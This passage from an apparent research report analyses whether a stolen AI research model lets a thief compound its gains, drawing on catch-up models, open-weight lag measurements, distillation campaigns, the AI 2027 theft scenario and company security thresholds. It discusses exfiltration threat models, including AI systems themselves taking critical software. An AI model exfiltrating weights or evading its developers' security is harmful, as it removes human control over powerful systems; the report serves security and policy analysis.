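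The model doesn't include theft, but its equations give an idea of its effect. In the first example above, hardware is ample and the gaps in technology and deployment are equal. If the follower steals enough to close the technology gap completely, the leader still uses its AI more widely and keeps learning from that use. Both gaps start growing again, and the leader has lost only about a year.

The model's tests of late action support this. Sytsma lets the follower slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the leader's income is five times the follower's. At full strength, these measures prevent a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology but in only 12% of cases with it.

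The catch-up equation and Sytsma's model both describe followers that copy. The equation always leads to a steady gap, but Sytsma's model often doesn't, because it assumes that the strength of catch-up doesn't grow with the gap. The same assumption about distance mattered for automated copyists. Sytsma notes that if catch-up did strengthen as the gap grew, endless divergence would generally turn into a very large but finite gap.

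### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Among AI models that follow the frontier, these have the best-measured lag, though estimates differ by several months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights became public. Epoch AI does something similar with its own index of capabilities.

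| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B at release (Raschka) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 at release (Raschka) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 at release (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo at release, 1 December 2026 (Raschka) | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, although the model itself hadn't changed.

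On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

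The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work such as research.

A lag of about four months is close to the first example of the catch-up equation, but we can't infer φ from it, because a follower could stay four months behind by doing good research or by copying well. The next table shows which values of φ would fit if the frontier grows at 2.3 a year. It then shows what happens if the frontier grows ten times as fast and the follower doesn't change.

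| Growth from the follower's own research | φ that fits a four-month lag | Gap after the frontier speeds up | Lag after the frontier speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 13 times | 1.3 months |
| 1 | 1.1 | 21 times | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 0.26 | 82 times | 2.3 months |

All three followers are about 2.2 times behind today. If the frontier sped up, the one that does most of its own research would fall furthest behind, because it is the worst at copying. This assumes its own research stays as slow as before, which a stolen research model could change.

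### How much followers owe to distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the best-documented way followers learn from leaders. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and says it has given them much shorter development times and lower training costs.

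None of this measures how many months distillation takes off the lag. If Lambert and Beren are right that most of the gains come from each developer's own reinforcement learning, the companies would still be fairly close without distillation.

Anthropic expects a bigger difference. Its *2028* (2026) puts US models at least several months ahead and argues that the lead could grow to 12–24 months if the US stopped both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which is close to the tenfold difference in the earlier examples. It also argues that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in software, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

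Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for the controls, so its estimate isn't neutral. But it isn't outlandish, since cutting φ from 1 to 0.1 in the catch-up equation would lengthen the lag from 4.3 months to about 14.

A natural experiment may already have begun. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90–99%. If distillation is the core of the followers' strategy, their lag should grow over the next few generations of models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November, but that is weak evidence against this, because its weights came out three weeks after the announcement and Moonshot probably did much of the training before the defences took full effect. Rivals can also distil other companies' models.

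Cutting off distillation would make stolen weights more valuable, because the victim can't block a thief from distilling the stolen copy. But that copy never gets newer, while a company that distils through a paid service can use each new model on the day it is released.

### Followers of a secret frontier

A thief that follows a secret research programme would probably lag further behind than open-weight developers appear to now, because their lag is measured against publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that appears four months behind is actually seven months behind. If the frontier grows at a continuous rate of 2.3 per year (about tenfold), it is then 3.8 times ahead of the follower, rather than 2.2 times.

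Open-weight developers can also learn from a frontier developer's new product that a capability is possible and roughly what it costs to run, and they can test their own models against the product. A thief whose victim releases nothing can do neither, and might spend months on an approach that the victim has already abandoned.

Followers are becoming more secretive too. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves. That would leave a thief with less to learn from laboratories other than the victim, which weakens the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy.

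On the other hand, the thief may be one of these followers. A company four months behind, with its own data centres, researchers and training methods, could combine a stolen model with what it learns in other ways. Its capabilities would advance less from the theft itself than an outsider's would, but it would be much better placed to use the model.

Secrecy matters most if progress speeds up. The catch-up equation assumes that copying starts at once and gets stronger as the gap grows, so a faster frontier shortens the lag. But if nothing leaks for the first three months, the lag can't fall below three months, however good the thief's researchers are. At a growth rate of 2.3, three months of secrecy keeps the victim's software at least 1.8 times better than anything the thief can copy. At a rate of 23, it keeps the software more than 300 times better.

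## The theft in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed published account of a stolen research model. In it, China's leading AI project, DeepCent, steals the best model of the leading American developer, OpenBrain, and then tries to keep up. The scenario uses invented names to avoid singling out real companies.

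AI 2027 gives numbers for both sides' progress, so we can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other and with the growth equation. The scenario isn't evidence that a theft would go this way.

### The numbers in order

The scenario measures research speed with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a developer makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, but not for gains from having more compute.

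In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5. AI 2027 says China could increase its research speed by "nearly 50%" if it stole the weights. By mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal a model, and they debate whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

In January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could double OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, triples it. China has waited for a model more advanced than Agent-1, and steals Agent-2 in February. The table combines figures from the scenario with figures from *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), one of the supplements published with it.

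| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | About 6 months |
| February 2027 (theft) | 3 | Not given | Not given |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | Not given |
| June 2027 | 10 | Not given | Not given |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 months |
| October 2027 | Not given | Not given | 2 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | Not given |

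OpenBrain improves its security after the theft and loses no more weights, although one spy keeps passing know-how to China until August. By then DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less hardware. China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%.

In the scenario, Russia also steals know-how from American companies, but it has no serious AI project of its own and so gets little use out of what it steals.

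### Where the figures come from

Some of these numbers are better supported than others. The AI Futures Project attached a footnote to the claim about Agent-1, but it explains why automated research is a dangerous capability, not how the figure was derived. AI 2027 seems to assume that the thief would get almost the same speed-up as the victim.

The footnote on the six-month lag relies on one comparison. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. AI 2027 treats the real gap as wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model internally for some months. The same adjustment for unreleased models raised the earlier estimates of open-weight developers' lag, and six months is well within the range of those estimates.

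The multipliers from March 2027 onwards come mainly from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). The paper estimates that a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmer much faster and more cheaply, would speed up the coding part of research about a hundredfold. Overall progress would be only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. A superhuman AI researcher, which could match the company's best researcher at all the thinking involved in research, also much faster and more cheaply, would make overall progress 25 times as fast. The figure of 25 rests mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

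The compute figures are better supported. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the leading company will have about 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, and Chinese AI development about 12%. A later forecast focused on Europe, also titled *Compute Forecast*, finds a Chinese share of 11% in 2026 plausible and notes that it fits Epoch AI's estimate of 11.5%.

I can't find a derivation of the two-month lag, the number that matters most for whether the theft compounds.

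### Three effects of the theft

The theft first gives DeepCent a jump in its level of AI capability. It was about six months behind and now has OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, though it needs time to get the model running well. DeepCent's chips are a mix of types that are hard to use together. According to the AI Futures Project's footnotes, Agent-2 fixes most of this within about a month, and DeepCent then uses its chips almost as efficiently as American companies do. The stolen model therefore also gives DeepCent a one-time increase in effective compute.

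DeepCent's research then speeds up. The calculations below, which are original to this report, estimate by how much. They assume that without the theft, DeepCent would have stayed six months behind OpenBrain, with the multiplier OpenBrain had six months earlier. They also assume that the multipliers grow by a constant percentage each month between the dates Dean gives.

| Date | DeepCent's multiplier without the theft | With the theft | Ratio |
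|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 1.9 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 3.2 | 10 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 11 | 200 | 18 |

Compared with DeepCent's own path without the theft, this is a strong growth effect, as with a complete copy when *r* is above 1.

OpenBrain also speeds up, from a multiplier of 3 at the time of the theft to 25 six months later, so the capability gap can widen even as the lag shrinks.

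### A shorter lag and a wider gap

One measure of the capability gap is how long OpenBrain's researchers would need to make the same progress without AI. Two months at a multiplier of 10 equal 20 months of progress without AI. The next table adds up OpenBrain's multipliers over the period by which DeepCent trails.

| Date | Lag | Gap in pre-automation progress | Gap if the lag were still six months |
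|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027, just before the theft | 6 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 34 months | 58 months |
| October 2027 | 2 months | 12 years | 16 years |

The lag falls by two thirds between February and August, but the gap grows from about one year of human research to nearly three. By October the gap is about twelve years, although the lag is the same as in August. The October estimate depends on how quickly the multiplier rises during the autumn. With the multiplier of 50 that the scenario gives OpenBrain in September, the gap is closer to ten years.

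These are years of research, and a year of human research in late 2027 would achieve less than a year did in 2024 because ideas get harder to find. AI 2027 illustrates this with an example in which a multiplier of 100 halves the cost of training a given model every few days, but progress levels off after 5 to 10 halvings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would probably need about 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and 19 more to reach an AI vastly better than any human researcher. In August, OpenBrain has just reached the superhuman researcher, and a gap of 34 months puts DeepCent about a third of the way from the superhuman coder to that milestone. In October, DeepCent has the superhuman researcher that OpenBrain had in August, and OpenBrain is more than halfway to the next milestone.

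The last column shows that the theft still helps. Without it, the gap in August would be about two years larger.

### Checking the lag against the complete-copy model

The theft in the scenario is close to a complete copy. DeepCent steals the weights, and AI 2027 supposes that Chinese intelligence has been collecting OpenBrain's know-how for years, including some of its code.

In August, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute. With λ at 0.6, a thief with half the compute takes 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as long to make the same progress, so its lag grows by about a third of a month every month. The table compares this with the scenario and with the lags implied by Dean's multipliers. I calculate those implied lags by finding when OpenBrain had DeepCent's current multiplier.

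| | April | August | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the theft | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Lag in the complete-copy model | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Lag stated in the scenario | Not given | 2 | 2 | Not given |
| Lag implied by the multipliers | 1.0 | 2.3 | Not available | 1.7 |

The model fits the scenario well until August. Its October figure of 2.7 months is also close to the scenario's two months, but the model and the scenario diverge after that.

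The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because many other assumptions would also have given an answer near two months. With λ between 0.3 and 1.2, the model's lag in August is between 1.1 and 3.4 months. The compute share is uncertain too. One footnote implies that DeepCent uses only about three quarters of China's AI compute in August, which would raise the lag to 2.7 months. Using the shares in Dean's compute forecast, 12% and 20%, would lower the lag to 1.6 months.

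The scenario and the model also differ on whether the lag keeps growing. For it to stay at two months in August, DeepCent must progress as fast as OpenBrain did in June, at a multiplier of about 11. Half of OpenBrain's August pace is 12.5, so the scenario's figures are consistent with a steady lag. But in the model, a thief with half the compute reaches only two thirds of OpenBrain's June pace, so DeepCent would need another source for the remaining third to keep the lag steady.

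In Dean's forecast, 20 OpenBrain employees are leaking sensitive information to China in December 2026, 3 in April 2027 and 1 in August. Before China loses its last spy, it learns the capabilities and design of Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, and the plans for Agent-4. The complete-copy model assumes that the thief learns nothing after the theft, so it should overestimate the lag while the spies are active.

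This explanation gets weaker after August. China can still work through the plans it has, but it gets no new ones, and AI 2027 says that DeepCent will have to train its own models from then on. I would expect the lag to start growing then, but in Dean's figures it shrinks slightly by December, even though American cyberattacks have by then cut DeepCent's multiplier by 40%.

The model leaves out two other things that help DeepCent:

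- Agent-2 doesn't fully automate research, so the thief's staff still matter, and DeepCent has brought together the best researchers in China.
- OpenBrain doesn't train a new model from random numbers in 2027. Dean's compute forecast has Agent-3 come from further training of Agent-2, with about half as much compute as Agent-2 had already used. DeepCent can continue from the stolen weights in the same way, so it avoids most of the delay of training a successor.

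Further training still takes compute. Agent-3's further training lasts five months, from March to August, and DeepCent would need ten months to do the same training with the same share of its chips.

Under the model, it also seems to have made sense for DeepCent to wait for Agent-2. If DeepCent had stolen Agent-1 in June 2026, with the same half share of compute, it would have been 2.7 months behind by February 2027 and 4.8 months behind by August, so most of the benefit would have been gone. But by waiting, DeepCent risked OpenBrain improving its security before the theft.

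### Objections to the theft storyline

One reader who commented on the scenario before its release later thought China would probably also steal the weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4, partly because leading models may turn out smaller than the scenario assumes. The reader still considered a single theft plausible, but less likely.

A second theft would shorten DeepCent's lag. If DeepCent had stolen OpenBrain's newest model in August, it would be 1.4 months behind in December instead of 3.4 under the complete-copy model. Repeated thefts would keep it close even if nothing it stole compounded, so theft may help a follower more than the scenario shows.

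Other readers objected that the scenario underestimates China's chip production, citing a large new computing system from Huawei. The scenario's defenders replied that the system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy, and that those companies also invest four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. If the critics were right and DeepCent had as much compute as OpenBrain, the lag would stop growing in the model.

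Whether such a theft would happen is a matter of judgement. Dean reports a November 2024 poll at a security workshop in which 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. The AI 2027 authors also tested their thinking with tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved. The version described on the AI 2027 website, which they have run more than 30 times, begins in April 2027, when China already has the weights. Participants can therefore use it to explore what follows a theft, but not to estimate how likely one is.

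### What the authors have changed since

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people across the board, but they never presented it as certain, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They have since revised their forecasts several times, first towards slower progress and then back towards faster.

The revision that matters most for the theft is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. A significant reason was that the project now expected smaller research speed-ups before full automation. A thief would then gain less from a model like Agent-1 or Agent-2, since both would speed up research by less than the scenario assumes.

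Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and began estimating that date from how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies. That speedup is closer to what a thief would be stealing than the length of task a model can finish.

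The largest change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts actual acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before November, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

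In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. If the same is true of Anthropic, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4 for algorithms alone. A model stolen in late 2026 would then fall between the last version of Agent-1 and Agent-2, the model China steals. The scenario's speed-up therefore no longer looks exaggerated, although METR's estimate is uncertain and a thief without Anthropic's methods would get a smaller speed-up.

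The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040.

How much a theft helps the thief depends on whether the victim and the thief slow down. In the complete-copy model, a thief with half the victim's compute and a two-month lag catches up in only about three months if the victim stops. OpenBrain's managers face this problem in September 2027, when their safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. If both sides slow down, the thief can't use the pause to catch up, but it can still run the model it stole.

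## Whether research automation should set the bar for weight security

AI companies protect some models more heavily than others, mostly according to what someone could do with a stolen copy. This is hard to judge for a model that can automate research, because much of the harm would come from models built later with the stolen one.

### The case for treating it as the critical threshold

After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that leaked AI systems can keep getting more capable after the leak, and that a thief could use them to build stronger systems without first recruiting skilled researchers. They therefore want developers to be able to stop well-funded cyberattackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software. They propose that developers meet this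 standard by the time AI can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities, such as developing weapons that could kill tens of millions of people.

Suppose the victim's model can do all AI research but can't design a new pathogen, and its successor six months later can. The first model poses no biological risk if judged by its present abilities. But under the growth equation, a thief with a complete copy and a tenth of the victim's compute reaches the successor's level after about 24 months, or later if the thief has to train a new model. On this view, a company should protect a research model as strongly as it would protect the most dangerous model a thief could build from it before the world is ready.

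The argument rests on four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Returns to research (*r*) are above 1 | Mixed. Central estimates for AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, but rough corrections for fixed experiment compute bring them below 1 |
| The thief can close the loop | Partial. AI agents can tune small models about as well as companies do, but nobody has shown them producing a better successor to a leading model |
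| The thief has enough compute | True of a few states and large companies, but not of most other possible thieves |
| The victim doesn't outrun the thief | Weak. A thief with less compute falls further behind unless it keeps learning from the victim |

The last premise matters only when the harm depends on who is ahead, as in a military rivalry. A thief that wants a pathogen only has to reach a certain level of capability, however far ahead the victim is. The victim could use its lead to build defences, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. They expect attack and defence to stay more evenly matched in cybersecurity, where both could move at the speed of AI.

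The first premise is also stronger than the argument needs. Even with *r* below 1, a thief with enough compute could pass a dangerous threshold before its progress faded.

Clymer and colleagues are unsure that rapid improvement will happen, and say that AI may never cross their threshold. Their definition requires AI to improve with "little compute", but it sets the limit at 100 times what leading developers use for training, which is more than almost any thief has.

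### RAND's five security levels

Most proposals about weight security use a RAND scale that defines each level by the attackers a developer can withstand. Dean summarises it in the security supplement to AI 2027.

| Level | Attacker | Budget of up to | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a low-priority attempt | $10,000 | Weeks |
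| 3 | Leading criminal groups and insiders | $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on a standard operation | $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion | Several years |

Dean says a developer has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping such an attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months. In early 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3.

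The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters most for a research-automating model. States run more than 100 level 4 operations a year but save level 5 for their top priorities, and a model that could replace a leading laboratory's researchers would be an obvious candidate. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* suggests a useful target of making a model cost much more to steal than to recreate. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Defending only against level 4 operations would fall well short of the target for a model that expensive.

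### What the companies' thresholds require

The most detailed current threshold for research automation is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

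Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more compute together normally produce a 9-fold gain each year, the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain each year. The new rate must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help.

Anthropic's reason is that automated AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly, which is close to the compounding argument. But the policy doesn't discuss whether a thief could sustain that research, and a developer's own research could produce the same danger without any theft.

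| Anthropic's threshold | Recommended protection against theft |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Roughly RAND level 4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Automating research and development | Roughly RAND level 4, with groups backed by top-tier states explicitly included |

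Research automation therefore shares the top level with new biological and chemical weapons, and the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For research automation, Anthropic also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. That goes well beyond its earlier security standard, which as of May 2025 did not require protection against sophisticated insiders.

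Level 4 seems too low for the goal Anthropic sets. A top-tier state that badly wanted a model could mount a level 5 operation, and level 4 isn't designed to stop one.

These are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. On its own, it plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for threats. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace.

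The other two companies' terms below date from early 2025 and may have changed, given that Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it fully automates AI research. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI worries that progress could outrun its safety and security measures. The framework requires the same standard of security for a model that reaches "High" in AI research as for one that reaches it in biology or cybersecurity.

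Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 ranks research automation highest. It recommends roughly RAND level 2 for its biological and cyber thresholds, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Clymer and colleagues quote its reason, which is that misuse could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Of the three companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to basing its security levels on what a thief could build with a stolen model.

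### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet its research threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based the second statement on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

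Anthropic already appeared close to the threshold in the summer. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated that the private version of the report implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models at the time was low.

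Outsiders can't properly check the November decision because Anthropic had METR withhold some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to reach level 4, and the company says it is still working out the implications.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when security takes a long time to build. Dean estimates that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about twelve months, even if the government made it a top priority. If AI is improving at twice its usual rate, a company that needs twelve months has to start when its models are still two years of progress at the usual rate away from the danger. It can't rely on noticing the acceleration in time. Zinner found that Anthropic had added to its filing an admission that it had recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

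### Misuse that needs no compounding

Other dangers may call for strong security sooner. A thief can run a single copy of a stolen model on a small amount of hardware, remove its safeguards and ask it for help with a weapon. The thief doesn't need a laboratory or a training run, and the danger doesn't depend on *r*. Banerjee lists this kind of misuse among the main reasons to steal weights.

Dangerous chemical and biological capability also seems to be arriving before research automation. By July 2026, Anthropic had protections in place for its lower chemical and biological threshold, four months before it said it had met its threshold for research automation.

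One reply is that states are both the best able to steal a well-guarded model and the most likely to have the compute for automated research. This reply is weaker if the thief passes the model on. Banerjee thinks a state would probably not publish stolen weights, because admitting to the theft would harm it diplomatically, but it might sell them to another government.

Companies rarely have to choose between securing models against misuse for research automation and securing them against misuse for weapons and hacking, because the same file usually contains all of a model's abilities. A model that can both design pathogens and automate research needs the protection set by the stricter threshold. Research automation changes how much protection a model needs mainly when models gain that ability before the other dangerous ones, or when a company builds a specialised research model with little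 other dangerous knowledge. A security policy that covered only weapons and hacking would leave that specialised model poorly protected.

### What open-weight models and leaked know-how change

Banerjee also argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen weights are worth little more than what anyone can download. But a thief could take an unreleased model, which might be about seven months ahead of the best open-weight model, compared with four months for a released one. Banerjee agrees that an unreleased model could be well worth stealing if it greatly speeds up research.

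Open-weight models still weaken the compounding argument considerably. A group that would never have automated research on its own gains a lasting growth effect from a theft. But if it could download an equally good research model seven months later, the theft gives it only a seven-month head start. That head start could matter a lot when *r* is above 1, but preventing the theft would only delay the start of the group's loop. This assumes that developers keep releasing such models.

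The objection about know-how is that it is a more valuable target than the weights, and guarding the weights does not protect it, though know-how is also harder to guard. Dean notes that the weights take up about two terabytes, while a few kilobytes of text could hold a month's most useful discoveries. Dean also expects that even a group of 200 closely watched employees would probably include someone working for a foreign state.

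Brundage draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty, that companies should concentrate on protecting the weights. In his view, protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and those secrets are useful only to someone with the hardware to turn them into a good model.

Once the know-how has leaked, how much weight security helps depends on the thief's compute. Keeping the weights safe delays a thief with as much hardware as the victim by only about three months, the length of one training run, but it delays a thief with a tenth of the hardware by years. Weight security therefore greatly slows poorer thieves but only briefly delays a rival superpower with large data centres.

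### What heavy security costs

Brundage accepts much of the case against strict security. If fewer employees can use the weights, some can contribute less to the project, and if teams can't discuss their work, fewer people notice mistakes. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. Brundage considers it untenable for a company to adopt a measure that halves its speed when its closest competitor is only a few months behind.

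This original example compares the lead that security measures protect with the research time they take. Suppose a company is seven months ahead of a rival that would steal its model, and a theft would erase the whole lead. New security measures cut the chance of a theft this year from 60% to 10%, which saves 3.5 months of lead on average. If the measures slow research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress over the year, and they are clearly worthwhile. If they slow it by 50%, the company loses six months and would do better to accept the risk.

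The calculation includes only the company's lead. A theft that let an outsider on its own start improving AI would also harm people who have no stake in the company, while the slowdown would help competitors that steal nothing. A company acting alone will therefore tend to spend too little on security. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better protection.

Weight security can also be less of a burden than it first appears. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights. Even most of the company's own researchers only need to send the model questions and receive answers. A company can let that traffic through while tightly limiting what else leaves the data centre. Brundage compares the weights to the private keys that secure the internet, some of which are used every day even though they would be worth billions to a thief. Only a few models would need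 the strictest measures.

A model that does research needs access to code, experiments and large amounts of compute, so isolating it is more disruptive than isolating a chatbot. But automation also makes security easier, because fewer people need access to the company's secrets. Dean expects it to help the leading American company cut the number of employees with access to its newest secrets from about 2,000 to around 100.

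### If the gain is one-off

If a stolen research model gives only a level effect, its value to a competitor decays. If the victim's software becomes twice as good every six months, a copy that the thief doesn't improve is half as good as the victim's newest model after six months and a quarter as good after a year. The copy's value for making weapons doesn't decay in the same way, because the victim's progress doesn't make it less dangerous. Without compounding, the case for the strongest security would therefore rest mainly on misuse.

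If research automation set the bar, weight security would only have to hold for a limited time. In the example with a seven-month lead over open-weight models, a thief that took seven months to steal a model would gain nothing it couldn't download by then.

This works only if the thief gets each model late. If better security delays the first theft by six months but the thief then takes the newest model, the thief loses six months of use but gets a better model than the one it would have stolen earlier. In AI 2027, China follows the same logic when it decides to wait for Agent-2.

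The main danger then becomes repeated theft. The next table, which is original to this report, assumes that the thief tries every three months, takes the newest model whenever it succeeds, and has the same chance of success each time.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one theft in two years | Average age of the thief's newest copy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99% | 4.5 months |
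| 10% | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 5% | 34% | 4.9 years |
| 1% | 8% | 25 years |

If the gain is one-off, reducing the chance that a theft succeeds from 50% to 10% is a major achievement, even though the victim will probably still lose a model within two years. The thief goes from a few months behind to more than two years behind, and would usually do better with open-weight models.

If one theft can start a loop that the thief could not start otherwise, the middle column matters more. Dean's standard of stopping 95% of attempts (the 5% row) still leaves a one in three chance of a theft. To keep that chance below 10%, the victim has to stop about 99% of attempts.

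Real theft attempts wouldn't be independent of each other. Banerjee notes that a thief might have only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards, but wouldn't be surprised if thieves had many. The number of chances depends largely on whether the victim notices. Discovering a theft quickly does a lot to prevent the next one, which is especially valuable when each theft brings only a one-off gain. It helps much less against a thief that can already improve the stolen model without further thefts.

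A company that slows its own progress has to protect each model for longer, because a stolen copy falls behind more slowly. Chan and Huamani report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. If a slowdown lengthened the doubling time of the victim's software from six months to twelve, a year-old stolen copy would be half as good as the newest model instead of a quarter as good.
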